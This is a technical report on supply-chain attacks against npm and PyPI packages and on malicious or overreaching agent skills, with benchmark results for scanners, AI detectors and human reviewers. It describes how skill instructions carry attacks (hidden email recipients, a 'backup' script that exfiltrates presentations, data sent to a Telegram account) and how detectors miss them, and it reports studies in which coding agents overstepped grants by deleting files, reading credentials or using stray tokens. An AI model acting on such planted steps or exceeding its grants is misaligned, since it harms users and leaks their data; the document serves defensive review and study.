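Endor Labs, a security company, compared axios 1.14.1 with the clean release before it and found a single change, the added dependency on `plain-crypto-js`. None of the 86 files in axios imported that package, which was there only for its install hook. As with keyv, the library's own code was unchanged, and the attack was visible only in `package.json`. npm 12 would now block the hook, but it would not block the same code if it were in the library itself.

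### Releases that differ from their public source

Many people inspect a package by reading its GitHub repository, but npm does not require a package to match its repository, or even to have a public one. Willison (2026) notes that the malicious axios versions had no accompanying GitHub release, and suggests treating that as a warning sign. This is easy to check, though some legitimate projects also publish without a release.

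The best-known example is the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust and gained the right to make releases. The release archives of versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a build script that was not in the public repository. When someone built the software from the archive, the script extracted hidden code from files that looked like test data and added it to the compression library. On some systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote-login service.

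The repository contained the test files but not the script that activated them, so someone who read only the repository would have seen unreadable test data, which is normal for a compression tool. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered the backdoor about five weeks after the first affected release, while investigating why logins had become half a second slower.

### Reviewing one version and running another

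In all four cases, a reviewer who examined the right files could have found the problem. That is impossible when the installer fetches files created after the review.

Version ranges are the most common reason that dependencies change after review. If the report builder's `package.json` lists `example-charts` at `^2.1.0`, npm may install any version from 2.1.0 up to but not including 3.0.0. Two installations a week apart can therefore run different code. Specifying exactly `2.1.0` pins only that package, because its own dependencies may still have ranges.

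Tags cause the same problem in build workflows. A Git tag is a label, such as `v2`, that points to a specific commit in a repository, and the repository's owner can move it. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* describes how, in March 2026, attackers moved many version tags of trivy-action, which runs a security scanner in GitHub workflows. A workflow that named one of those tags would fetch different code the next time it ran, even though the workflow file had not changed. Naming the commit by its hash prevents this.

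Even an exact version number may not identify one set of files. A PyPI release can have separate files for different systems and Python versions, and publishers could once add more at any time. Robert reports that since July 22, 2026, PyPI has refused new files for releases older than 14 days, to stop attackers from poisoning old releases.

Some programs also download scripts or data while they run. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes a campaign that published its packages within 48 hours. They had no install hook. Their instructions told developers to load the package, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that loading it fetched a malicious program suited to the machine's operating system from one of three servers. The malicious program was never in the package, and whoever controlled the servers could replace it at any time. (Despite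 the campaign's label, it is uncertain whether models had invented the names or the attacker had generated them at random.)

Harmless programs make such downloads too. The report builder might fetch a currency table, which is fairly safe if the program only does arithmetic with the numbers. If it fetches a script to run, or settings that decide which function to call, the download is part of the program and needs the same review. The author can include the file in the component, or record its hash and have the program reject any file that doesn't match.

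### Which measures close which cases

| Measure | Lookalike name | Invented name | Maintainer takeover | Release differs from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with hashes | No | No | Only for releases made after the lockfile | Only for releases made after the lockfile |
| Local copies of approved packages | Yes, if the approver checks the package | Yes, if the approver checks the package | Only for releases made after the copy | Only for releases made after the copy |
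| Waiting period | If someone finds the attack in time | If someone finds the attack in time | If someone finds the attack in time | If someone finds the attack in time |
| Build provenance | No | No | If the attacker cannot use the project's release workflow | Mostly, since it identifies the source |
| Reproducible build | No | No | If the attacker left the public source alone | Yes |

### Lockfiles and local copies

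A lockfile lists the exact version of every package that a project installs, including indirect dependencies, with a cryptographic hash of each. The hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and finding a different file with the same hash is infeasible with current methods. The installer computes the hash of each download and stops if it doesn't match the one in the lockfile, so the code that runs is the code the reviewer could have read.

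Pinning dependencies in a lockfile works only if the installer can't change the lockfile. An ordinary install command can rewrite it, for example when an agent adds a package. pnpm and npm both have a `ci` command that installs what the lockfile specifies and fails if the lockfile doesn't match the project's declared dependencies. Reviewers should treat a changed lockfile as changed code. If the AI system chose a lookalike package, the lockfile also ensures that every machine installs it. Lockfiles delay security fixes too, until somebody updates them.

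An organisation can keep its own copies of approved packages, on a private server or in the project itself. If the installer cannot reach the public registry, a request for an invented package name fails. This protection is lost if the installer falls back to the public registry when the private server lacks a package, because an attacker can register the missing name there.

The drawback is that someone has to approve each package. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports figures from Bloom Security, a company with an interest in the problem. Bloom found that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting indirect dependencies. At 350 a month, one developer's agents would generate about 16 approval requests per working day.

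### Waiting before installing new releases

A waiting period makes the installer skip releases below a set age, which gives researchers and automated scanners time to examine them. pnpm 11 made a 24-hour wait the default in April 2026 (Kochan, *pnpm 11.0*). npm has offered a similar setting since February 2026 but leaves it off by default.

A 24-hour wait would have kept out the malicious axios releases, which were available for about three hours. pnpm's stated reason for its delay setting is that registries usually remove malicious versions within an hour. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which had an attack window of less than a week. That review supports a seven-day wait more strongly than a one-day wait.

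pnpm's default is also looser than it sounds. According to the notes for pnpm 11.1.3, if the installer selects a version that is too new, it adds that version to a list of exceptions, prints a message and installs it. This matters most for a package that someone registered this morning, since it has no older version to choose instead. When the user sets a waiting period explicitly, even to the same 24 hours, pnpm switches to a strict mode that asks for approval or, on a build server, stops.

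The blogger insanitybit (2025) doubts that waiting periods work and objects that they delay fixes for bugs and security flaws. The delay is a real drawback, which pnpm reduces by letting its audit command exempt versions that fix known flaws, although an exempt package loses the protection. Whether a wait works depends on how soon someone notices the attack. Most of the recent attacks on large packages have been fast and easy to notice, and a week's wait would probably have stopped them. It would not have stopped the xz backdoor, and malicious code with a date trigger can stay inactive until the wait is over.

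### Provenance and reproducible builds

Build provenance is a signed record of which repository, commit and workflow produced a release. On npm, it accompanies trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a release directly from a project's build workflow, without a stored password or token. According to Endor Labs, legitimate axios 1.x releases came from such a workflow, while the attacker published 1.14.1 by hand. npm accepted it because the project still allowed publishing with a stored password or token. An installer can reject such a release. For example, pnpm has an optional policy that rejects a version with weaker publishing evidence than earlier versions.

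The provenance record establishes where a release came from, but an attacker who controls the workflow gets a valid record. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports a compromised npm package with valid provenance. Similarly, in the elementary-data attack, the project's own workflow published the malicious commit. Trusted publishing itself has also had a flaw. Adebayo reports that npm identified a trusted repository by its name rather than its permanent ID, so anyone who obtained a name its original owner had given up could publish the package. Bloom Security found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, and GitHub released a fix on October 2, 2026, almost four months after the report.

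A reproducible build gives identical files whenever the same source is built with the same tools, so anyone can rebuild a release and compare the result with the published package. Any difference means the package contains something that did not come from the source. Comparing the xz release archive with one generated from the repository would have exposed the altered build script. The same check would have exposed the extra dependency in axios, if the attacker had not changed the repository. The keyv attackers did change the repository, according to Elastic Security Labs, so a rebuild might have reproduced their malware exactly. Many projects do not build reproducibly, often because their tools insert the build time or a folder name into the output.

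### An example with 79 packages

A lockfile makes static review possible again because the code can no longer change between the review and the run. The remaining difficulty is the amount of code to review. Zimmermann and colleagues found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, though their data end in April 2018 and the numbers may be quite different today.

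Suppose `example-charts` brings in 79 packages, each with 1,000 lines of code and two releases a year. Without a lockfile, the report builder's dependencies change 158 times a year, or about every two days, so any review is soon out of date. A lockfile fixes the versions, but the reviewer still has 79,000 lines to read. At 400 lines an hour, the report builder's own hundred lines take 15 minutes to review, while the packages take almost 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work.

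Updates add more code to review. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that checking one new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would mean reading over 100,000 changed lines, or about 250 per release. At that rate, checking one update to each of the 79 packages would mean reading about 20,000 lines, which would take about 50 hours.

The risk of a compromised account also grows with the number of maintainers. Nobody knows how often maintainers lose control of their accounts, but if each of the 39 has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, and these events are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁹, or about 32%. At 0.1% each, it is just under 4%.

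Organisations could share the work of reading packages. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that vetting the 1,500 packages that others depend on most would cut the average number of unvetted packages from 79 to about 8. In this example, that would leave 8,000 lines to read, which would take 20 hours. Scanners can also reduce the reading, for example by listing which of the 79 packages start programs or contact the network, which few charting packages need to do. They would still miss some calls that a package assembles as it runs.

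It may be easier to drop the dependency from a generated component. An AI system can write a simple bar chart in perhaps 200 lines, which a person can read in half an hour. The new code will lack a mature library's years of bug fixes, so this makes sense for a bar chart but not for encryption.

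## Instructions that a model carries out at run time

A reviewer can pin every dependency, read every line of code and still approve a component that will rent a machine, if the component also contains instructions for a model. Suppose the report builder is an agent skill, and its SKILL.md file includes this step:

```
Before building the report, make sure enough capacity is available.
```

No file in the skill contains `request_machine()`. A model generates the command only after the review, when it interprets the sentence. Wu, Wang and colleagues explain in *SkillScope* (2026) that an agent loads a skill's full instructions only when a user's request matches its description, and the model then chooses which scripts and commands to run.

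*Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that the user approves a skill once, at installation, and that this approval covers every action the skill later directs. The skill's instructions also reach the model with the same authority as the operator's own, and nothing marks them as untrusted.

### One instruction, several outcomes

The same sentence can lead to different actions, depending on the model, its permissions and the task:

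| Circumstance | What the agent might do | Within the grant? |
|---|---|---|
| A cautious model | Check the free memory and ask the owner if there is too little | Yes |
| A more eager model | Check the free memory and call `request_machine()` | No |
| No cloud token in reach | Try to order a machine, fail and report the error | Yes |
| Another project's token on the same disk | Use that token to order a machine | No |
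| A report on one week's sales | Find enough memory and continue | Yes |
| A report on ten years' sales | Run short of memory and order a machine | No |

Experiments on coding agents have found large differences of this kind, although the agents mostly overstepped by deleting files or reading credentials. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave 500 harmless tasks to four agent products with six underlying models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, a framework that stops to ask before continuing, and in up to 27.7% in more permissive ones. (A framework is the software that connects a model to its tools.)

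The wording of the instructions also affected how often agents overstepped. The researchers wrote two otherwise identical versions of each task, with and without a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do. On paired tasks, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the passage and in none with it. An owner can therefore reduce the risk by replacing the capacity sentence with "Use only this machine. If it runs out of memory, stop and report the problem." Qu and colleagues suspect that the agents were matching the passage's wording instead of working out the limits, so such a passage may not help in cases it doesn't cover.

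### Code, instructions or both

A skill can lead to an acquisition in three ways:

- **The code acquires.** A script calls `request_machine()`, and the instructions merely tell the agent to run the script. A reviewer can find the call by reading the code, unless one of the earlier pathways obscures it.
- **The instructions ask for it.** SKILL.md tells the agent to order a second machine when the queue is long, and no script does so. A code scanner finds nothing, but a person who reads the file sees the request.
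- **Only the combination acquires.** A script sets the number of machines to whatever number it receives, and SKILL.md tells the agent to run it with the number of sales regions. The script stays within the grant if the number is 1, and the instruction doesn't mention machines. A company with eight regions gets eight machines.

*From Instructions to Exploits* describes a skill for editing presentations that requires the agent to run a "backup" script after saving the file. The script sends the presentation to an outside server. The instruction looks like routine housekeeping, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so a reader has to consider the instruction and the script together to see that every edited presentation leaves the company.

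Combined cases can also arise by accident. Printing a password while debugging a script does little harm on a private screen. When the script is part of a skill, the framework passes the printed text to the model, which then has a credential that nobody meant to give it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills and found leaks in 520. Printed output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues classed as vulnerabilities rather than attacks. In 76.3% of cases, a reviewer had to read the text and code together to recognise the leak, while 3.1% involved text alone.

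Wu and colleagues instead found that most excessive actions came from instructions. They confirmed actions beyond the user's task in 6,590 of 68,312 skills. Instructions caused such actions in 5,541 skills and code in 1,498, including 449 skills where both did. The two studies are compatible because Wu and colleagues classified excessive actions by their source, while Chen and colleagues classified leaks by what someone must read to recognise them. An instruction can cause harm that a reader recognises only after opening the script it names.

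The scanner in *From Instructions to Exploits* makes this connection automatically. It uses a language model to translate each instruction into statements from a fixed list of operations, such as reading a file or running a command. It then combines these statements with an analysis of the scripts and applies fixed rules to the result. On 117 malicious and 117 benign skills, it caught 95.2% of the malicious ones, averaged over five models, and about one in five of its alarms was false. But the translation leaves out general descriptions of a task because they name no operation, so it would probably leave out the capacity sentence.

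### How agents handled malicious skills

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, May 2026) tested what agents do when a skill contains a harmful step. Each of its 141 tasks starts with an ordinary request, such as drafting an email, and gives the agent a skill for the job. The skill is malicious in 91 tasks and benign in 50. Ten of the malicious tasks use skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace, and the researchers built the other 81 by adding a harmful step to popular benign skills. Several of the harms amount to resource acquisition, including excessive computation, elevated permissions and enrolment in an outsider's command system. The researchers used dummy servers and fake credentials to keep the tests safe.

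The researchers specified in advance what would count as a successful attack, for example a hidden recipient in an outgoing email. Automatic checks looked for that evidence in the files, commands and network records. Where success depended on meaning, a language model judged the record and had to cite the passages it relied on. An agent received credit for blocking an attack only if it reached the harmful part and then refused, gave a warning or made the step harmless, so failing earlier for another reason did not count.

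Zhuang and colleagues also ran scanners on the skill files without starting an agent. The best third-party scanner flagged 50 of the 91 malicious tasks and 4 of the 50 benign ones. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, flagged none. These engines mostly look for known files and patterns, and an instruction to copy an extra person into an email matches neither. The researchers' own scanner, which prompts a language model to check whether the files imply unsafe behaviour, flagged 80 malicious tasks and 2 benign ones. This result probably overstates the scanner's accuracy, because the same team designed its prompt and most of the attacks.

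The agents themselves carried out many of the attacks. In this table, "simple tools" means the model had only a basic interface for running commands. The last column combines runs that never reached the harmful step, runs with no evidence of an attack or a block, and inconclusive runs.

| Model | Framework | Attack succeeded | Agent blocked it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Simple tools | 43 | 0 | 48 |
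| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Simple tools | 55 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku | Simple tools | 27 | 1 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Simple tools | 17 | 30 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked far more attacks in Claude Code than with simple tools, but it also carried out nearly twice as many. Both numbers rose because the agent completed more of each skill's steps. With simple tools, 56 of Claude Haiku's runs were inconclusive, so its low count there is not good evidence of caution. These models all date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

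Attacks succeeded most often when the harmful step resembled ordinary setup work, such as changing a configuration file or connecting a service. An instruction to order a machine before a large job may succeed for the same reason, because that step also looks like setup.

### Adding evidence from a trial run

In November 2026, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, measured how much a trial run adds to reading a skill. They collected 400 malicious and 300 benign skills, some of them from the benchmark MalSkillBench. They developed their system on 560 skills and tested it on the other 140, of which 80 were malicious. The system works in three steps:

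1. A static scanner searches the files using 58,674 pattern rules.
2. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 tries out the skill in an isolated container for up to five minutes. It skips dangerous steps and reports what it skipped, while the container records system calls, network traffic and file changes.
3. Other language models read the skill along with the evidence from the first two steps, then give a verdict with citations.

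To separate the contributions, the researchers kept the models in the third step the same and varied the evidence given to those models. The F1 score combines recall (the share of malicious skills that the system flags) and precision (the share of flagged skills that are malicious).

| Evidence | Malicious skills found, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill files only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
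| Files and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Files and trial run | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| All three | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Static findings alone made the system flag far fewer skills of both kinds. Harmful instructions often match no pattern, and the models may have treated the lack of serious matches as evidence that a skill was safe.

The trial run helped most, but part of that gain may have come from Opus reading the skill rather than running it. When the Opus agent refused a dangerous step, the system treated the agent's report of the refusal as evidence if it could trace the step to the skill's files. A second model could have noticed the same step without running anything. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to give the final models Opus's reading of the skill without a trial run.

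Each skill also had only one trial, and another run might have taken different steps. The study did not test skills designed to get past this particular system.

One of the five false alarms involved a research skill. The system flagged it because its installation command downloads and runs a vendor's script, and because the skill sends an access key to an outside service. Running the script is a supply-chain risk, but both actions fit the skill's purpose.

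### Comparing purpose with authority

A reviewer cannot predict every command a model will choose, but can often work out which commands it would be able to carry out. The reviewer can then compare the skill's stated purpose with the access it requires. The report builder has to read the sales database and write a file. Neither task requires a cloud token, so the reviewer can refuse one if the instructions call for it. Without that token or another credential that would work, the agent cannot obtain a second machine in response to the capacity sentence, whichever model it uses.

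This comparison can expose a harmful skill even when each step looks technically normal. Wu and colleagues describe a skill that records a user's periods of focused work and graphs them. Its instructions also direct the agent to collect network settings and command history and send them to an outside Telegram account. A person who knows what the skill is for can see that this is excessive without any special tool.

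A skill's own declaration of what it can do is a poor guide. The format has an optional field for listing tools, but in at least one major agent, listing a tool only removes its confirmation prompts, and unlisted tools remain available. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills, of which 6,061 had a readable header. Only 770 of those declared any tools, and 59% of the 770 understated what their files could do. The field also cannot express access to credentials.

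Reviewers therefore have to infer a skill's authority from all its files. Pandey and colleagues found signs that half the skills could run shell commands and 13% could read credentials. They suggest reading the riskiest combinations by hand, such as the 397 skills that had both credential access and a network connection. Looking only for malice would miss much of the problem, because four in five of the skills with the greatest reach showed no sign of harmful intent. These figures come from a scanner run by the researchers' own company, and no one outside the company has evaluated it.

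A skill's general purpose may still be too broad a standard for judging its actions. Sending a report to a company server is reasonable if the user asked to share it, but excessive if the user wanted a local summary. Wu and colleagues test whether an action is necessary by repeating the task without it and checking whether the agent still achieves the user's goal. Their tool identified 95 of 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of 100 others. When a language model judged necessity from reading alone, without seeing any runs, the tool found 82 and wrongly flagged 25.

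### Why a verdict applies to one setup

A skill may behave differently when its owner changes models, even if its text stays the same. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested skills with harmful instructions inside images that the agent needed for its task. In Claude Code, Kimi-K2.6 failed to recognise the instruction in 46.3% of cases, but usually tried to follow the instructions it recognised. The newer Kimi-K3 tried to follow only 17.8% of those it recognised. An upgrade can therefore change both whether a model recognises an instruction and whether it tries to follow it. If a model had been safe only because it overlooked an instruction, an upgrade could make it less safe.

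Changing the framework may matter even more. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 harmless tasks on 20 combinations of framework and model. Agents overstepped in 4.8% of runs with one combination and 57.2% with another. The framework accounted for 56% of the variation and the model for 21%, and the rest depended on the pairing. The highest rate came from OpenHands with the model GLM-5, although OpenHands had been the most cautious framework in the same group's earlier tests. *SNARE* deliberately focused on the situations that most often caused trouble for each combination, so its rates are not typical of everyday use.

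Users' standing preferences might also affect the result, but the evidence is weak. Zhuang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code a profile of an impatient developer who dislikes confirmation requests. With the profile, the agent blocked 52 attacks instead of 56, and 31 attacks succeeded instead of 33, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

An approval should therefore name the model, framework, permissions and kinds of task it covers, and the owner should repeat the trial runs when any of these changes. A finding about authority stays valid for longer, because replacing the model does not give the report builder a credential to order machines if it had none before.

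## How much scanners, AI reviewers and human reviewers find

A reviewer can miss a step that acquires resources even when it is visible in the code. Researchers measure reviewers' performance with recall (the share of the harm a reviewer flags) and precision (the share of flags that are correct). A scanner that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, so the two figures need to be read together.

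Nearly all published measurements concern malice. Pandey and colleagues point out that studies of agent skills report whether a skill is malicious, but do not separately measure what it is able to do. Most of these tests do not cover a report builder that rents a second machine without malicious intent, so their results are only a rough guide to non-malicious overreach.

### Scanners on npm packages

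Guo and colleagues ran their 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 benign npm packages. These are the results for four of them, one in two modes:

| Tool | What it does | Recall | Precision | Benign packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Flags any use of a listed function | 98.7% | 50.4% | 6,234 |
| Packj, trace mode | Also runs the package in a sandbox | 95.5% | 56.8% | 4,656 |
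| GuardDog | Matches patterns and follows data from sensitive sources to the network | 89.9% | 97.0% | About 180 |
| SocketAI | Asks a language model to judge the code alone | 44.4% | 98.2% | About 50 |
| IntelGuard | Gives a language model similar known malware to compare | 93.8% | 98.2% | 108 |

Packj's static mode found almost all the malware, but it also flagged 86% of the benign packages. Of the tools that use no language model, GuardDog had the best balance between catching malware and avoiding false alarms. Two of its 22 rules, one for install scripts and one for suspicious links, produced over 90% of its detections. It caught only 7% of the packages that build and run code at runtime. The benchmark may favour GuardDog slightly, because the researchers used it and one other scanner to find the lines that their experts then judged.

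Of the tools mentioned earlier, only SocketAI and IntelGuard used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, which was small and, by late 2026, old. IntelGuard's recall was 49 percentage points higher. SocketAI prompts the model in three rounds. The second round instructs it to challenge its own findings, and the model then dropped many correct detections. It also gave real malware scores too low to reach the cut-off. SocketAI reads at most 20 files per package, so it did not read some payloads in deep folders. IntelGuard splits a package into pieces and looks up similar code in a library built from more than 8,000 threat reports.

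Guo and colleagues attribute the whole gap to how each tool organises the model's evidence. That seems right, but the comparison does not isolate the value of the library, because the tools also differ in self-criticism and in how many files they read. IntelGuard may also have had an advantage if its threat reports describe packages in the benchmark, which draws partly on public advisories. The researchers had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description, so the company's own version may do better.

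Most of the malware in this benchmark, about 4,350 packages, sends data to an attacker, while 236 packages install something that persists and 232 steal credentials. Tools detect malware best when several suspicious steps occur together. One trained classifier, a version of the tool SAP, caught 3.2% of packages that only collected data and 79.3% of those that also sent it out. A lone call to `request_machine()` resembles the first case, which is harder to detect.

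The same classifier's recall fell from 87% on packages published in 2021 to 39% on those from 2023. Attackers were disguising their code less than before, but they had started to write short, plain programs that looked like ordinary packages. IntelGuard's recall stayed above 91% throughout, perhaps because its examples describe what malware does, while the classifier had learned the appearance of older malware.

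### What disguise changes

About 1,265 of the malicious packages used some disguise, and the researchers found none in the other four-fifths. SocketAI missed 3,569 packages, so at least 2,300 of those it missed had no disguise that the researchers found.

Results for the disguised packages vary widely between tools. In this table, SAP, Cerebro and ProfMal are trained classifiers, and GENIE is a set of data-flow queries.

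| Technique | Packages | A weak result | A strong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text and names | 541 | SAP (two versions) and Cerebro: 26.6% or less | Packj, static mode: 86.0% |
| Misuse of install hooks | 352 | GENIE: 14.8% | IntelGuard: at least 66.7% |
| Checks of the surrounding machine | 81 | ProfMal: 25.9% | IntelGuard: at least 66.7% |
| Resistance to analysis | 42 | SAP (two versions) and Cerebro: 5% | Packj, static mode: 100% |
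| Deletion of traces | 31 | SAP (two versions) and GENIE: under 10% | GuardDog: 97% |

Packj's 86.0% on scrambled text overstates how well it detects malicious packages, because it flags benign packages at the same rate. The last two rows cover so few packages that 5% is about two.

Malicious packages with two or three disguise techniques escaped more detection tools than those with one, but those with four or more escaped the fewest of any group. Guo and colleagues explain that heavy disguise leaves detectable traces, such as unusually random text and large decoding routines.

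### Scanners on agent skills

Skills are harder to scan because the harmful part may be a sentence. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from public sources and generated 3,214 more, keeping only those that misbehaved in a trial run. The other 27 came from the test files of existing scanners. Eight of the configurations show the range:

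| Configuration | Uses a language model? | Recall | Precision | Benign skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Yes | 98.4% | 80.5% | 937 |
| Cisco, with model | Yes | 92.7% | 71.4% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Yes | 86.6% | 84.6% | 620 |
| SkillScan-Security | No | 84.0% | 56.6% | 2,542 |
| Cisco, rules only | No | 35.6% | 78.5% | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | No | 28.7% | 93.2% | 82 |
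| VirusTotal | No | 21.6% | 99.5% | 4 |
| Skill Security Scan | No | 8.7% | 28.5% | 858 |

Skill Security Scan flagged more benign skills than malicious ones, so on this benchmark a coin toss would have been better.

Where the harm was in the code, AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of skills. Where it was in the written instructions, it caught 74.8%. Cisco's rules fell from 46.9% to 18.7%. Sentry's full mode hardly changed, at 99.8% and 97.6%. (The paper's abstract says that the best scanner collapses on instruction attacks, but its detailed results do not support this for Sentry.)

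The benchmark's "resource abuse" category covers cryptocurrency mining, floods of network traffic and programs that copy themselves until the machine stops. Sentry's full mode exceeded 91% recall on every category, including this one. Much of "resource abuse" is heavy use of a machine that the skill already has, so the categories for persistence, credential theft and privilege escalation are closer to resource acquisition.

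The scanners rank very differently on the 703 public skills. Of these skills, 86.3% contain instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first, and two accounts published 81% of the set. VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6% on the full benchmark to 87.9% on the public skills, because it recognises the malware that the fake prerequisites deliver. It caught 3 of the 33 public skills that steal credentials. Anyone who chose a scanner based on recent attacks would probably have chosen VirusTotal, which would have missed most other kinds of attack.

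### How AI reviewers go wrong

In November 2026, *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues) tested six detectors with newer models on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The best was skill-vetter, a set of written instructions that a coding agent follows to inspect another skill. With the small open model Qwen3.6, it missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the benign ones. With GPT-5.4, it missed slightly fewer malicious skills but flagged 31% of the benign ones. It also cost an estimated 51 cents per skill with GPT-5.4, compared with about a tenth of a cent with Qwen3.6.

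The researchers then read the detectors' reports to find out why the detectors had made mistakes. The largest group of findings among the false alarms (36%) concerned access to credentials or local settings. One detector blocked a telephone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued it, which is how the skill logs in.

For the four detectors that used a language model, I count a miss as avoidable if the detector had identified the behaviour.

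In 934 of 1,243 misses (75%), the detector found the harmful step but dismissed it or rated it too low to block. It found nothing in only 21%. The same skill can appear several times in these counts, once for each model. These detectors were better at finding harmful steps than at judging them, and a written grant makes that judgment easier. For example, a reviewer who knows that the report builder may use one machine does not have to rate the severity of a request for a second.

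Yang and colleagues excluded skills with a legitimate purpose but potentially harmful behaviour, the cases closest to honest overreach, because the detectors have no separate verdict for them.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, used a broader standard. Two annotators read 180 skills from ClawHub without seeing any scanner's output, and settled on 69 that raised a definite concern a person should review, whether or not the skill was malicious. Against those judgements, the registry's language-model scanner had a recall of 61%, VirusTotal 25% and the static scanner 22%. These estimates apply to a pool of 276 skills with complete records, not to the whole registry, but they suggest that scanners do much worse on questionable skills than on outright attacks.

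### When harmful items are rare

About half the skills in MalSkillBench are malicious. In a public registry the share is far smaller. *Do Not Mention This to the User* confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. Here is what happens if Sentry's full mode, with its recall of 98.4% and its 937 false alarms in 4,000 (23.4%), scans 100,000 skills with that share:

1. There are 160 harmful skills, and the scanner flags 157 of them.
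2. There are 99,840 harmless skills, and the scanner flags about 23,390 of them.
3. Of roughly 23,550 alerts, 157 are real, which is one in 150.

In general, if *b* is the share of harmful items, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless items that the scanner flags, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so the same scanner that had 80.5% precision in the benchmark has 0.7% precision here.

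The answer depends heavily on *b*, and estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills and confirmed only 95 as malicious. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, out of a total that *MalSkillBench* gives as 3,984. The 76 include republished copies, but the reviewers did not have time to check every flagged skill. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 during a large attack on the registry.

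| Harmful skills | Share | Alerts for each real case |
|---|---|---|
| 95 of 98,380 | 0.10% | About 250 |
| 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% | About 150 |
| 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% | About 13 |
| 341 of 2,857 | 12% | About 3 |

Reviewing 23,550 alerts by hand would take about 870 hours at the pace of the experts who checked the labels for the npm benchmark. They spent about 287 hours on 7,787 packages, or 2.2 minutes each, with tools pointing them to the relevant lines.

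Cutting false alarms helps far more than raising recall. If 0.16% of skills are harmful, the scanner can raise no more than about 6 false alarms per 4,000 skills for half its alerts to be real. VirusTotal raised 4, but because it would miss 78% of the harmful skills, only about a quarter of its alerts would be real. A large scan can still produce a manageable list. The detector in *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 of 150,108 public skills, and manual review confirmed 400, but the number it missed is unknown.

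Overreach by well-meaning agents is probably much more common than malice, judging by the experiments on coding agents described earlier. If 5% of generated components exceeded their grants, and a scanner caught them as reliably as Sentry catches attacks, about one in every five or six alerts would be a real case. However, it is doubtful that a scanner would catch overreach that reliably.

### Human reviewers

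People miss a great deal when nobody tells them what to look for. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 participants, most of them software engineers, to review a 160-line change with two security flaws. One flaw wrote a user's password to a log file. The other protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break. The researchers assigned participants to four groups:

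| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the weak protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist for this change | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

A single security instruction raised detection from 3% to 46% for the first flaw and from 21% to 61% for the second. Adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the checklist was short and covered both flaws. Participants who had no security instruction often said they had concentrated on other things, and one assumed there would be a separate security assessment. The participants were volunteers with nothing at stake, and more than two-thirds of the people who opened the experiment did not finish it. The exact rates may therefore not carry over to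 a workplace, but the difference is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) describes a similar experiment in which participants could review the code a second time. Braz and colleagues report that many developers who miss a common flaw can find it once someone warns them that it is there. An equivalent instruction for a generated component is easy to write: "This job may use one machine for one hour. Does anything here obtain more?"

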